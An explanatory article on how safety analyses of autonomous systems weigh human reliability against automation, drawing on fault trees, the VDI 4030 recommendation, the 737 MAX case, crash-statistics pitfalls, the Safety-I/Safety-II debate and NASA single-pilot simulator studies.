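# Human reliability in the design of autonomous systems: how safety analyses weigh people against automation

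## What a safety analysis does and where people enter it

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task for long periods without a person controlling each step. Examples include driverless taxis, robots that work beside people on an assembly line, and control software that runs a chemical plant overnight. These systems still need people to design and repair them, and often to watch them or be ready to take over. Designers use a safety analysis, an estimate of how the system could hurt someone and how often, to decide which safety tasks to leave to those people and which to give to the machine.

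A safety analysis usually begins with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm and an assessment of how likely and severe each one is. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual written for NASA, describes a version that a team can carry out early, while the design is still on paper. The team lists the system's dangerous elements, using experience and checklists. It then looks for events that could make each element cause an accident, judges how serious the accident would be, and decides where preventive measures are needed. Starting early saves money because a safety requirement added late can force a redesign.

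### A small fault tree

To work out how probable a particular accident is, engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to it. They put the accident at the top and work backwards, asking at each step what would have to go wrong immediately before. Causes join at OR gates, where any one of them is enough, or at AND gates, where all of them have to occur. Broken hardware, software errors and human errors can all appear at the bottom of the tree, so a driver's lapse gets a probability just as a stuck valve does.

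Methods of this kind came out of American missile and aerospace programmes in the early 1960s. An early calculation for Apollo gave such a low chance of taking astronauts to the Moon and back that NASA turned to non-numerical methods. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the agency saw the value of probabilities only after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

Imagine a car that brakes by itself for obstacles while a person in the driver's seat watches the road. A collision needs the machine to fail and the person to miss the failure, or to react too late. The two events meet at an AND gate, and the probability of an accident is their product:

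**P(accident) = P(machine fails) × P(person misses it, given that failure)**

Suppose the automatic brake fails at one obstacle in 1,000, and the person misses one in ten of those failures. The car then hits one obstacle in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, so the person cuts the risk tenfold. Engineers use the term "safety credit" for the risk reduction that an analysis assigns to a person or device. The same arithmetic applies when a person drives and an emergency brake stands by, but the credit then goes to the brake.

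The analyst needs the probability that the person fails given that the machine has already failed, which can differ from how often attentive people overlook an obstacle on an ordinary day. Fog that obscures the camera's view may obscure the person's too, and a person who has supervised a nearly faultless machine for months may no longer be looking. Reliability engineers call this dependence, meaning that one failure is more likely once the other has happened. In the extreme case, the person fails whenever the machine does, so the conditional probability is 1 and the analysis can give the person no credit, however well they performed when assessed alone. Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore tell analysts to write the condition into the description of each event in such a sequence.

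A fault tree includes only the faults that its analyst considers realistic. Stamatelatos and colleagues pass on some ground rules that earlier analysts used to keep trees to a manageable size. One is to leave out conditions beyond the design range, which is the range of conditions engineers built and tested the system for. Beyond that range, the machine may be of no use and a person may have to carry on alone, but a tree drawn by this rule has no branch where an analyst could credit that person. Another rule, which works in people's favour, is to leave out "errors of commission", harmful actions that nobody foresaw, because the list of possible ones is endless.

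A safety analysis can also credit equipment with recoveries that people make. If the analyst does not show detection and repair as separate events, the failure probability of a part includes the chance that someone notices the failure and restores the part in time. A technician's good work then makes a pump look more reliable in the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues want the analyst to decide at the outset how the tree will treat such errors, and to check every ground rule against the specific problem. Still, the conventions shift credit between people and machines before anyone estimates a probability, and they do not all shift it in the same direction.

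### Where people act

An analyst who puts a person into the tree has to define human reliability. *Menschliche Zuverlässigkeit* (2015), Part 1 of guideline VDI 4006 from the Verein Deutscher Ingenieure (VDI, the association of German engineers), defines it as a person's ability to carry out a task under given conditions, over a given interval of time, within accepted limits. A work error is an action that exceeds one of these limits.

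On this definition, a person's reliability depends on the task and the conditions. A driver has one reliability for braking in daylight and another for braking in fog after two hours of watching the car drive itself. Analysts express each as a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at the task on one occasion. Part 2 of the guideline, VDI's *Menschliche Zuverlässigkeit* (2017), which covers these probabilities, expressly leaves culpability aside and treats the person as one component of the system.

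People perform several tasks around an autonomous system besides watching the road. Designers choose the sensors, set the thresholds at which the software acts and define the conditions of use. Maintenance staff inspect, calibrate and repair the system. Supervisors watch the machine at work and can stop it. A remote operator in a control room may approve a manoeuvre when a stranded vehicle cannot resolve the situation by itself. A fallback operator, on board or remote, takes over when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

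In the small tree, design and maintenance affect P(machine fails). A badly calibrated sensor raises that figure and a careful inspection lowers it, yet in the finished diagram both look like properties of the equipment. Supervision, remote help and takeover affect the probability that a person misses the failure. Sträter (2021), in *Risikofaktor Mensch?*, a talk to German engineers, uses the usual terms for this division. People at the "sharp end" operate the system and make active errors, which take effect at once. People at the "blunt end", such as designers and managers, make latent errors, which can go unnoticed for years. Comparing humans with machines therefore means comparing people at the sharp end with equipment whose failure rate already includes the work of people at the blunt end.

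### The VDI recommendation of 2022

In April 2022 VDI published VDI-EE 4030, an eleven-page expert recommendation titled *Berücksichtigung menschlicher Zuverlässigkeit bei der Gestaltung autonomer Systeme* ("Consideration of human reliability in the design of autonomous systems"). It comes from the VDI committee on human reliability and safety, chaired by Oliver Sträter, a professor of work psychology at the University of Kassel. The committee wrote it for manufacturers, testing institutes, safety engineers, industrial designers and ergonomics specialists, with self-moving vehicles and robots, automatic process controls and intelligent software in mind.

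The committee begins with people's expectation that automation will do the work faster, better or more safely. It contrasts this expectation with the accidents in industries that automated early, especially nuclear power and aviation. Its central claim is that, in practice, safety assessments often underestimate the positive contribution of people and overestimate that of the machine. To correct this, it recommends assessing autonomous systems with the methods of VDI 4006 Part 2.

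VDI sells the full recommendation and makes only the front matter public. There, the claim rests on the experience of experts. The front matter contains no sample of safety analyses and no count of how many erred in which direction. In its rules for writing such documents, VDI (2018) describes expert recommendations as positions on technical questions that volunteer specialists draw up. These specialists have seen many industries, from railways and shipping to nuclear plants, so their impression is worth considering, but it doesn't show how often the error occurs or how large it is.

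The headings give a better idea of where the committee expects analyses to go wrong. In order, they cover task-oriented versus goal-oriented behaviour, the effects of human behaviour on the reliability of the whole system, events inside and beyond the design range, the scope of the analysis, and recommendations. Sträter had discussed many of the same topics, with examples, in his talk fifteen months earlier.

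Task-oriented behaviour is doing the specified job as the designers intended. Goal-oriented behaviour is what people do when another aim competes with that job. Sträter gives an example from the first weeks of the Covid vaccinations. He estimates that a trained vaccinator makes an error about once in 1,000 injections. When vaccine runs short, staff try to get six doses where the plan provides for five, and somebody breaks the rules by mixing the remains of different vials. Sträter puts the chance of an error under these conditions at about one in ten. Both figures are rough orders of magnitude, and he offers no vaccination data for them.

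He combines the two kinds of behaviour with the design range, using a partly automated car:

| | Within the design range (good weather) | Beyond the design range (fog, darkness) |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver watches the traffic** | Person and machine both add to reliability | The person has to take over and correct the machine |
| **Driver looks at a phone** | The person's contribution is lost | Neither contributes, and the system is unsafe |

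Sträter thinks designers focus on the attentive driver in good weather. He puts the March 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in the opposite corner of the table, where the automation did not work as intended and the person was following other goals.

Sträter also drew a fault tree for the automated car on each assumption about the driver. The automation improved safety if the driver kept watching the road and reduced it if the driver gave in to distraction. The small tree shows how changing only this assumption can change the estimate a hundredfold. If the brake again fails at one obstacle in 1,000, and Sträter's two rough figures are used as the chance that the person misses the failure, the car hits one obstacle in a million with the task-oriented driver and one in 10,000 with the goal-oriented driver.

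This complicates the committee's claim. In Sträter's example the automation looks too good because the analyst has thought too well of the driver.

### Expecting too much of people

Safety authorities have also warned about this error. HSE, Britain's regulator for safety at work, tells companies not to treat operators "as if they are superhuman", and not to assume that an operator will always be present, detect a problem and act at once. It also objects to precise, usually very low, probabilities of human failure given without documented assumptions or sources. It lists these pitfalls alongside risk assessments that ignore people completely, so it evidently encounters both errors.

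The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation, so it rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Such ratings determine how strict the requirements for the equipment are, so counting on the pilots lowered the standard that MCAS had to meet.

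Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) re-examined the assumption, drawing on preliminary findings from the accidents. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the horizontal tail surface as MCAS would, but it had not simulated the faulty sensor that caused the movement. On the real flights, that sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had several problems to sort out at once. The formula requires the chance that pilots miss the nose-down movement *given the sensor failure* and all its other effects, but Boeing had tested only how they respond to the movement by itself.

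The first of the two aircraft had flown with the same fault on its previous flight. A different crew worked out that the automatic trim was pushing the nose down, switched it off, and flew by hand to a landing. The NTSB found that even this crew's response did not match what Boeing had assumed. Pilots saved one of the three affected flights, a much lower rate than the analysis had assumed.

The same analysis can therefore both underrate people and expect too much of them. An analyst may count every crash that today's drivers cause, leave out the crashes they prevent, and then rely on those same drivers to take over at a moment's notice when the automation fails. Finding such errors requires examining the analysis part by part, starting with the data on which its other figures depend. These are accident data, along with the experiments and rescued flights that fill some of the gaps in them.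 The next parts are the numbers assigned to people, the numbers assigned to machines, and the link between the two, expressed by the words "given that failure". After these come the standards that limit how much credit an analyst may claim for either side. Understanding these parts makes it possible to ask how human performance can serve as a benchmark for a machine, which methods treat both contributions on equal terms, and what designers should require as a result.

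## Why accident records show human errors and miss human saves

Investigators reconstruct what the crew did when an airliner crashes, but no one investigates when a crew notices that the plane is coming in too fast, slows it and lands on time. In a report for NASA, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) put the probability of being in a fatal accident on a commercial passenger jet at two in ten million. So for every accident that experts analyze, millions of successful flights get very little attention.

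In a well-known story from the Second World War, Allied analysts mapped the bullet holes on returning planes to decide where to add armour, which was too heavy to put everywhere. They first thought of reinforcing the places with the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended the places with none, because planes hit there had not come back. He had data only on the planes that survived. Aviation safety analysts have the opposite problem, because they have extensive records of accidents but little data on flights that landed safely.

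These missing flights matter to a designer who wants to replace a person, because the designer needs to know how often that person prevents an accident. Call a situation dangerous if it will end in an accident unless someone acts. Then:

**accidents = dangerous situations × share that the operator fails to resolve**

If a million flights produce ten accidents, eight of them involving human error, the crews may have faced 10,000 dangerous situations and resolved all but ten, or faced only 20 and resolved half. The accident records could look the same in both cases. Replacing the crews with a machine that resolves 99% of dangerous situations would raise the number of accidents from ten to 100 in the first case, but lower it to one in every five million flights in the second. A designer can't tell which would happen from the fact that 80% of the accidents involved human error.

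The example is simplified, since people create some dangerous situations themselves. A machine doesn't drive drunk, so an analyst should exclude the situations caused by drunk driving before counting those the machine would have to handle. However, accident records don't include the situations that remain after this exclusion.

Safety records miss human saves for several reasons. Regulators require detailed reports of accidents and incidents, but the reporting systems have no place to record good work that kept a flight safe. Pilots and tower controllers told the NASA team that people in their jobs see handling routine disturbances as part of the job, which discourages them from reporting it. Trained observers sometimes write down what a crew did well, but their databases have codes for errors and none for recoveries, so the good work is recorded in free text that is hard to analyse. If a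 pilot acts early enough, an observer may also see nothing to record.

Companies have nevertheless used accident files to argue for removing people. Holbrook and colleagues cite Uber, which was exploring air taxis with NASA at the time. Uber named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy "as quickly as possible". Uber may have been right about air taxis, but it could not show this from a list of crash causes. In the example above, the same reasoning would mean assuming that crews face 20 dangerous situations instead of 10,000.

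### From malfunctions to 157,000 interventions

Holbrook and colleagues say that analyses of aviation accidents find human error in up to 80% of them. They contrast this with a figure from a working group that reported to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, in 2013. The group found that crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights. They usually do so smoothly. As well as accident and incident reports, the group had data from trained observers who had watched 9,155 normal flights around the world.

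In ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for the magazine of a US pilots' union, a NASA team combined the two percentages. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jets made about 629,000 successful flights for each one that ended in an accident. The calculation then goes:

- 629,000 flights × 20% with a malfunction = about 126,000 interventions per accident
- 126,000 ÷ 80% of accidents involving human error = about 157,000 interventions per accident involving human error

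The NASA team calls this a thought exercise and concludes from it that "pilots cause safety every day". The same article promotes the union's campaign against flying with fewer pilots, which the figure obviously helps.

The figure counts interventions, not all of which prevented an accident. Airliners have backups for their important systems, and many malfunctions would not have caused an accident even if the crew had only noted them for the mechanics. If one malfunction in 1,000 would have ended in an accident without the crew, pilots prevent about 157 accidents for each one that involves human error. If the share is one in 100,000, they prevent one or two. If it is one in a million, accidents involving human error outnumber the accidents prevented by about six to one. The result depends almost entirely on this share, which the article does not estimate.

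The 157,000 figure also undercounts the pilots' contribution, because it omits flights where nothing breaks. On those flights, crews still avoid storms, resolve conflicts with other traffic and catch one another's mistakes. But the calculation compares pilots with an empty cockpit, while a designer wants to compare them with a machine, which might handle some of the same malfunctions just as well.

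### Errors on flights that land safely

Pilots also make mistakes on flights that end well. According to KUNC's *Air Safety on Autopilot* (2011), a committee studying cockpit automation found manual flying errors on one in four normal flights that safety auditors had watched. The same calculation as before gives about 197,000 flights with a manual flying error for every accident involving human error. This does not mean that pilots nearly crash 197,000 times for each such accident, and the 157,000 interventions were not necessarily all near-crashes either.

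The one-in-four figure is more useful as a base rate. The committee found a manual flying error in a majority of the accidents it studied, but these errors are also common on flights that land safely. If they occur on a quarter of all flights and on just over half of accident flights, a flight with such an error is about three times as likely to end in an accident as a flight without one. That is a real difference, but much smaller than "most accidents involve pilot error" suggests. The estimate is also rough, because an auditor in the cockpit and an investigator at a crash site notice different errors.

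Departures from procedure are more common still. Holbrook and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, where published arrival routes set the path and the altitude at each point. Only 12.4% of the flights fully kept to the route, even though the analysts allowed a margin of 300 feet up or down and a mile to either side. If investigators found a deviation beyond that margin in a crashed plane's track, they could have found the same in about seven of every eight other arrivals.

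Counting these deviations as saves would be just as wrong. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the reasons for them are still unknown. Some crews may have been steering around a thunderstorm, in which case the deviation kept the flight safe. The track alone doesn't show whether a crew was adapting sensibly or flying carelessly, so someone has to ask the crew.

### Where "94% of crashes" comes from

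The best-known figure for road traffic is that human error causes 94% of crashes. It goes back to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), a two-page summary from the US road-safety agency. Between 2005 and 2007, the agency's investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 sampled crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, representing about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", which they assigned to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2%, and the surroundings, such as an icy road, in 2%. In the other 2% it was unknown.

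NHTSA defines the critical reason as the immediate reason for the event that made the crash happen, and adds that it is often the last failure in a chain. If a driver with worn brakes comes round a badly designed bend into low sun and looks up a second too late, the investigator may well choose the late look as the critical reason. The percentages then leave out the brakes, the bend and the sun. NHTSA says the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", nor as a finding of fault.

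The 2% for vehicles is also limited because investigators looked at the vehicles only from the outside. They mostly found visible problems such as bad tyres, and NHTSA warns that the figure may not represent internal faults. Even so, a Maine resident sent the document to the state legislature with a note saying that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%, as part of an argument that no data show vehicle inspections make roads safer. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Solution* (2020) criticises organisations and senior officials for the same misreading.

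Forecasters reason that if drivers cause over 90% of crashes, removing the driver should remove over 90% of crashes. Philippe Crist and Tom Voege call this claim untested in *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018), a report from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank. They point out that investigators often infer human error because they have found nothing wrong with the car or the road. These judgements vary widely. For instance, estimates of the share of crashes that involve fatigue range from under 5% to nearly 40%.

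Investigators' habits don't fully explain the high share of crashes attributed to human error. Crist and Voege also cite an American study that used instruments in people's cars to record their everyday driving. It captured more than 1,000 crashes and found human error in nearly 90% of them. But this finding doesn't justify a forecast that automation would prevent the same share of crashes. A driver who misreads a confusing junction has made an error, but a machine may misread it too. Pedestrians and cyclists will still make mistakes around automated cars. The forecast also assumes that automation causes no new crashes, which a study of human drivers' crashes cannot establish.

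Crist and Voege still expect automation to reduce road casualties. By their figures, drink and drugs play a part in about 41% of fatal US crashes. This is a much better argument for automation than the 94% figure, because driving while intoxicated is an error that a computer cannot make. Driverless taxis have since built up crash records, which are a better basis for a forecast than any list of human errors.

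### Situations that people avoid

Besides dealing with the dangers they meet, people stay out of many dangerous situations altogether, and then the records contain neither an accident nor a save. Kane, Black and Koopman (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, call the resulting mistake the "human filter pitfall", in which an engineer uses data from human-driven vehicles to argue that a driverless vehicle will be safe.

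Their hypothetical example is an automatic emergency brake that works badly when an obstacle appears in a tight curve. Drivers habitually slow down for such curves, so the brake rarely has to act there and its record looks fine. An engineer then puts the same brake into an autonomous car that takes curves as fast as the tyres allow, even when it could not stop within the distance it can see. The car now depends on the brake in tight curves, where human drivers rarely needed it.

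Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the brake fails at one obstacle in 1,000 on ordinary roads and at one in two in tight curves. When people drive, only one emergency in 10,000 happens in a tight curve, so the brake's overall failure rate is about 1.05 in 1,000, which an engineer would not find unusual. If one in 100 of the autonomous car's emergencies happens in a tight curve, the same brake's failure rate rises to about 6 in 1,000.

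A fault tree misses human saves when the analyst copies P(machine fails) from years of operating data without noticing that drivers helped keep it low. If the analyst then leaves the driver out of the new design, that probability still includes the benefit of the driver's caution.

The same filter affects the choice of tests, because engineers often build test scenarios from the types of crash that people have. Kane and colleagues object that an autonomous car might handle all of these perfectly and still fail in ordinary situations that people manage without thinking. Safe Autonomy's *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), a page on Koopman's blog that excerpts their paper, gives the example of light haze, which a driver would hardly notice but which could make a machine's perception fail. Simulating more miles would not reveal this problem unless someone had thought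 to include haze in the simulation.

American drivers covered about 85 million miles for each road death in 2016, according to the same excerpts. Crash data describe very little of that driving, and an autonomous car has to be able to do all of it.

### Safety-I, Safety-II and the objections

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel has built a general theory on this imbalance. He calls the view that a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong Safety-I. Experts who take this view look for the causes of failures and remove them, and they see people mainly as a source of failure. Under his alternative, Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right. He argues that things go right largely because people keep adjusting their work to conditions that written procedures don't cover, so safety experts should study ordinary work as well as accidents. Holbrook and colleagues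 adopt this approach and treat the two views as complementary, as does Hollnagel in remarks quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that he has described his opponents wrongly. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, argued that Safety-I has very little to do with what engineers have done for at least 70 years. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, published another critique of Safety-II in the same year. In *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), Leveson sets Hollnagel's two columns beside her own account of normal engineering practice:

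| | Safety-I | Safety-II | Engineering practice, according to Leveson |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety means** | As few things as possible go wrong | As many things as possible go right | Freedom from losses that the people concerned find unacceptable |
| **People are** | Mainly a liability | A resource that keeps the system flexible | Responsible for preventing and handling hazards, and sometimes better than full automation |
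| **Variation in how people work is** | Harmful | Inevitable and useful | A concern only when it goes beyond safe limits |

She says that no industry has ever simply waited for accidents. Hospitals sterilise instruments before anyone gets infected, engineers carry out hazard analyses before they build, and industries also monitor normal operation. Aviation supports her point. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) report in *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* that Continental Airlines audited everyday threats and errors in 1996 and then developed an error-management course for all its pilots. Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, compare the idea behind these audits to defensive driving. The 20% figure in NASA's thought exercise comes from audits of this kind, so the best evidence for unrecorded saves exists because airlines were already monitoring normal flights.

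The NASA team replies that the audits look for the wrong things, or at least too few things. Observers record threats, errors and how crews recovered from them, but much of what keeps a flight safe happens before any threat appears. A survey used in British and Irish air traffic control does record good habits, such as careful listening, but it covers only five areas of a controller's work. The team's reply seems fair. Leveson is right that engineers study normal operation, but they have mostly looked for signs of trouble in it.

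Her second objection, that "things that go right" is too vague to count, is harder to answer. Almost anything can go right without making anyone safer. A chemical plant can meet its production quota every day while it poisons the neighbourhood. Researchers who want to count successes therefore have to say which ones matter. To do this, Holbrook and colleagues asked pilots and controllers how they anticipate problems, monitor for them, respond and learn, then looked for traces of such behaviour in flight data. In one recording, the crew reset the target speed in time to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet. The team needed both sources because only the crew could explain why they did what the recording showed. *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk from the test pilots' society SETP, also proposes a scale for grading interventions. These methods are a start on counting successes, but they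 do not yet give a rate that an analyst could put into a fault tree.

Leveson also warns against learning from success at all. A company that has had no accidents tends to believe its risk has fallen, when it may only have been lucky, and this overconfidence can lead to the next accident. The warning applies to people's saves too. If crews work around a design fault a thousand times, they deserve credit, but the design is still faulty. Leveson would fix the design, because she thinks engineers who depend on people to adapt have not done their job.

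Resilience engineers, the group closest to Hollnagel, reply that no design is ever complete. *Safe by design* (2020), a Surfing Complexity blog post sympathetic to both camps, explains their view that people always have to fill the gaps in a design. In their view, this usually helps and occasionally contributes to an incident, but investigators tend to notice only the cases where it does harm. *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, calls the corresponding way of managing safety "guided adaptability", as opposed to "centralized control".

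Engineers who follow Leveson and resilience engineers need similar evidence to choose between a person and a machine. An engineer who follows Leveson can include human recovery in a hazard analysis, but then needs to know how often it works. A resilience engineer who has collected a thousand successful adaptations needs to know how many similar attempts failed. Both need cases in which the danger is clear regardless of the outcome. Simulator experiments and reconstructions of rescued flights can provide some of them.

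## What experiments and rescued flights show about human contributions

Accident records don't show how many dangerous situations crews faced. Experimenters can set that number by simulating failures and observing how crews respond. NASA and the FAA did this in Oklahoma City, using a Boeing 737-800 simulator of the most realistic class that airlines use for training. Thirty-six pilots from five airlines formed 18 crews. Over two days, they repeatedly flew the route from Denver to Albuquerque, with storms along the Rocky Mountains and a live air traffic controller on the radio. Six of each crew's flights included a failure.

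To measure what a pilot contributes, the researchers compared flights with and without a second pilot in the cockpit. For each failure, six crews had both pilots at the controls. In six others, the captain was resting out of sight and hearing of the cockpit and could return only after two minutes. On the remaining six flights, a pilot flew alone.

### Six failures in a simulator

One failure was a leak that drained one of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues measured how long the pilots took to start the right checklist. Full crews took 0.9 minutes on average, and crews short of a pilot took about three times as long. When the captain was resting, most of the gap came from the experiment's setup, which kept him away for two minutes. Five of the six first officers did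 not start the checklist until he was back. Without that wait, they were about as quick as the full crews. Pilots flying alone really were slower, because they had to fly the aircraft by hand while they looked for the checklist.

Two of the lone pilots also lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One meant to hold his altitude but selected a different autopilot mode, and the aircraft dropped almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before he noticed. The other worked through his checklists with no autopilot engaged. The automatic throttle began the planned descent, and the aircraft lost 12,000 feet over almost ten minutes before he reached the note saying that the second autopilot still worked. Controllers had already cleared him to descend, so the descent did not conflict with other traffic. All 18 flights landed safely.

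In another scenario, the shaft that drives the left generator broke. Several warning lights came on, each with its own checklist, but only one checklist included the step of disconnecting the drive before it could cause more damage or a fire. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues found in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure* that lone pilots opened a first checklist as quickly as full crews did, but more often chose the wrong one. All of these flights landed safely too.

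In the hardest test, both generators failed at night with the backup generator already out of service. The battery would power a few instruments for at least 30 minutes, and the crews had no autopilot. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues report that every crew struggled. All 18 approaches were unstable at some point below 1,000 feet, and all but one crew lost cabin pressure. One pilot flying alone forgot the flaps and landed at 200 knots instead of about 140. A crew whose captain had been resting hit the runway harder than the aircraft's design allows. Both aircraft ran off the side of the runway, and the pilots steered them back on.

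The figures for a fourth failure, false airspeed readings, come from *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a review for the FAA by Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023).

| | Two pilots | Captain resting at first | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broken drive shaft:** ran the critical checklist | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| **Broken drive shaft:** lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
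| **No generators:** chose the airport with the best weather | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| **No generators:** ran off the side of the runway | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| **False airspeed:** noticed the warning light before more obvious alarms | 67% | 56% | 33% |

A second pilot seems to help most with working out what is wrong and looking for alternatives. When the generators failed, all six pilots flying alone headed back to Denver without asking about the weather elsewhere, although Denver had thunderstorms and low cloud. The second pilot helped much less with managing cabin pressure, because hardly anyone understood how that system behaves in an electrical failure.

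With six flights in each cell, however, luck could explain much of the difference. If crew size did not affect which checklist pilots chose after the shaft broke, full crews would still do at least this much better about one time in five. Individual skill also matters in such small groups. In the generator failure, a recently hired first officer was among the best performers, and a captain with many flying hours was the worst.

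The safe landings provide even less evidence about the risk of a crash. A pilot who crashed in one of every three such failures would still have about a 9% chance of landing safely six times in a row. Airlines have about two fatal accidents per ten million flights, so no simulator study of this size can show whether a smaller crew is safe enough.

The failures may also have been easier or harder to handle in the simulator than in a real flight. The crews knew the purpose of the experiment and met six failures in two days, so the later ones can't have surprised them much. But several pilots said that in a real aircraft they would have felt the falling cabin pressure in their ears before any alarm went off.

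### The second pilot and the first

The researchers concluded from the hydraulic leak that flying with fewer than two pilots would require a significant redesign of the automation. This is reasonable for today's 737 cockpit, which engineers designed for two pilots, but the leak provides little evidence about a cockpit designed for one.

The experiment also doesn't measure the total contribution of pilots, because there was always at least one in the cockpit. Suppose 1,000 Boeing 737s suffer a failure that none would survive without a pilot. With one pilot, perhaps ten crash, and with two, perhaps one. The first pilot then prevents 990 crashes and the second prevents nine. An experiment that compares two pilots with one can only detect those nine. An analyst who took that result as the whole human contribution would underestimate it by a factor of about 100.

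A campaigner could just as easily make the reverse mistake and use the 990 to argue for keeping the second pilot, although the first pilot prevents those crashes. Neither number measures how well an aircraft built to fly without pilots would cope with the same failure, since the 1,000 empty aircraft in the example are ordinary 737s.

Some people in the industry see smaller crews as a step towards having no pilots. ATI's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021), a British industry paper, cites Thomas Edwards, a director at NASA's Ames Research Center, who asked whether one pilot is a logical stepping stone to zero. Evidence that one pilot can perform nearly as well as two would not support removing the remaining pilot.

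### Europe's study of smaller crews

According to *Single-pilot airline operations*, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study in 2021 of two proposals for flying airliners with fewer pilots. In "extended minimum crew operations", two pilots are on board but one rests during the cruise, much as the captain did in the American experiment. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is on board.

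The research consortium, led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flights with one pilot resting are as safe as flights with two at the controls. Its concerns included a lone pilot who falls ill or dozes off, a colleague who is still groggy when called back, and the loss of cross-checking. The American experiment could not test grogginess because its captains sat in isolation and nobody woke them from a long sleep.

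The European finding is a lack of proof of safety, which is different from proof of danger. Regulators still have good reason to require proof from those who want to remove a pilot, and a rough calculation shows how reliable the replacement would have to be. Sarter and colleagues cite an Australian figure of one incapacitated pilot in 34,000 flights. If those flights had two pilots each, the rate for a lone pilot is about one in 68,000. If whatever took over from the lone pilot failed in about one of every 75 such cases, incapacitation alone would cause as many fatal accidents as airlines now have from all causes. This standard is somewhat too strict because many incapacitations are partial or pass quickly, but it leaves out everything else a second pilot does.

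Both sides of the debate have money at stake. Most large aircraft manufacturers and avionics suppliers are working on single-pilot aircraft, which would save airlines money on salaries and eliminate pilots' jobs. ALPA, the American pilots' union, argues against reduced crews in *A Gamble with Safety* (2024). In an earlier paper, summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation, the union pointed out that most proposals for smaller crews emphasise cost savings. It also cited more than a decade of NASA and FAA work as evidence that the risks of single-pilot flying "far outweigh its potential benefits".

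The experiment gives the union some support, since pilots rated their own safety as unacceptable when they had to handle these failures alone. But manufacturers can also use the NASA researchers' conclusion, quoted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Cutting Back?*, that the adaptability of human crews is instrumental in safe recoveries "even in SPO" (single-pilot operations). Dubois reports in *New Research and Technologies Fuel Single-Pilot Operations Debate* that Airbus is making progress with the technology while support grows for keeping two people in the cockpit.

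### Fourteen rescued flights

Experiments can only include failures that the experimenters thought of. Sarter's team at the University of Michigan studied 14 real accidents that ended better than one might have expected, to see how crews respond to events nobody planned for.

The team sorted the crews' actions with a framework that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. Skill-based behaviour is practised and almost automatic, such as flying by hand in good weather. Rule-based behaviour applies a known procedure to a known problem, as when a crew runs the checklist for a failed engine. Knowledge-based behaviour means working out a solution from an understanding of the system when no procedure fits. The team listed only actions that went beyond routine skill and simply following checklists.

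In July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered this so unlikely that they had no procedure for it. A fault tree limited to conditions the aircraft was designed to handle would have left this failure out.

The aircraft kept turning right and was in danger of rolling over. The crew found they could steer it a little by giving the two remaining engines different amounts of power. When the nose dropped they added power to both engines, and when it rose they reduced it. Denny Fitch, an instructor who was travelling as a passenger, came forward to work the throttles. He had read about a Japanese airliner that crashed in 1985 after losing its hydraulics, and had practised flying on throttles alone in a simulator. The DC-10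 reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where a wing hit the ground just before touchdown and the aircraft broke up and burned. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived.

This DC-10 would certainly have crashed without its crew, probably with no survivors. It is much less clear how much credit an analyst should give the next crew. American investigators had other DC-10 pilots try the same emergency in a simulator and concluded that nobody could land the damaged aircraft safely on a runway. They wrote that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations", but a safety analysis has to use the performance that one can reasonably expect. Captain Alfred Haynes named luck as the first factor in the outcome, including the clear weather and the flat land.

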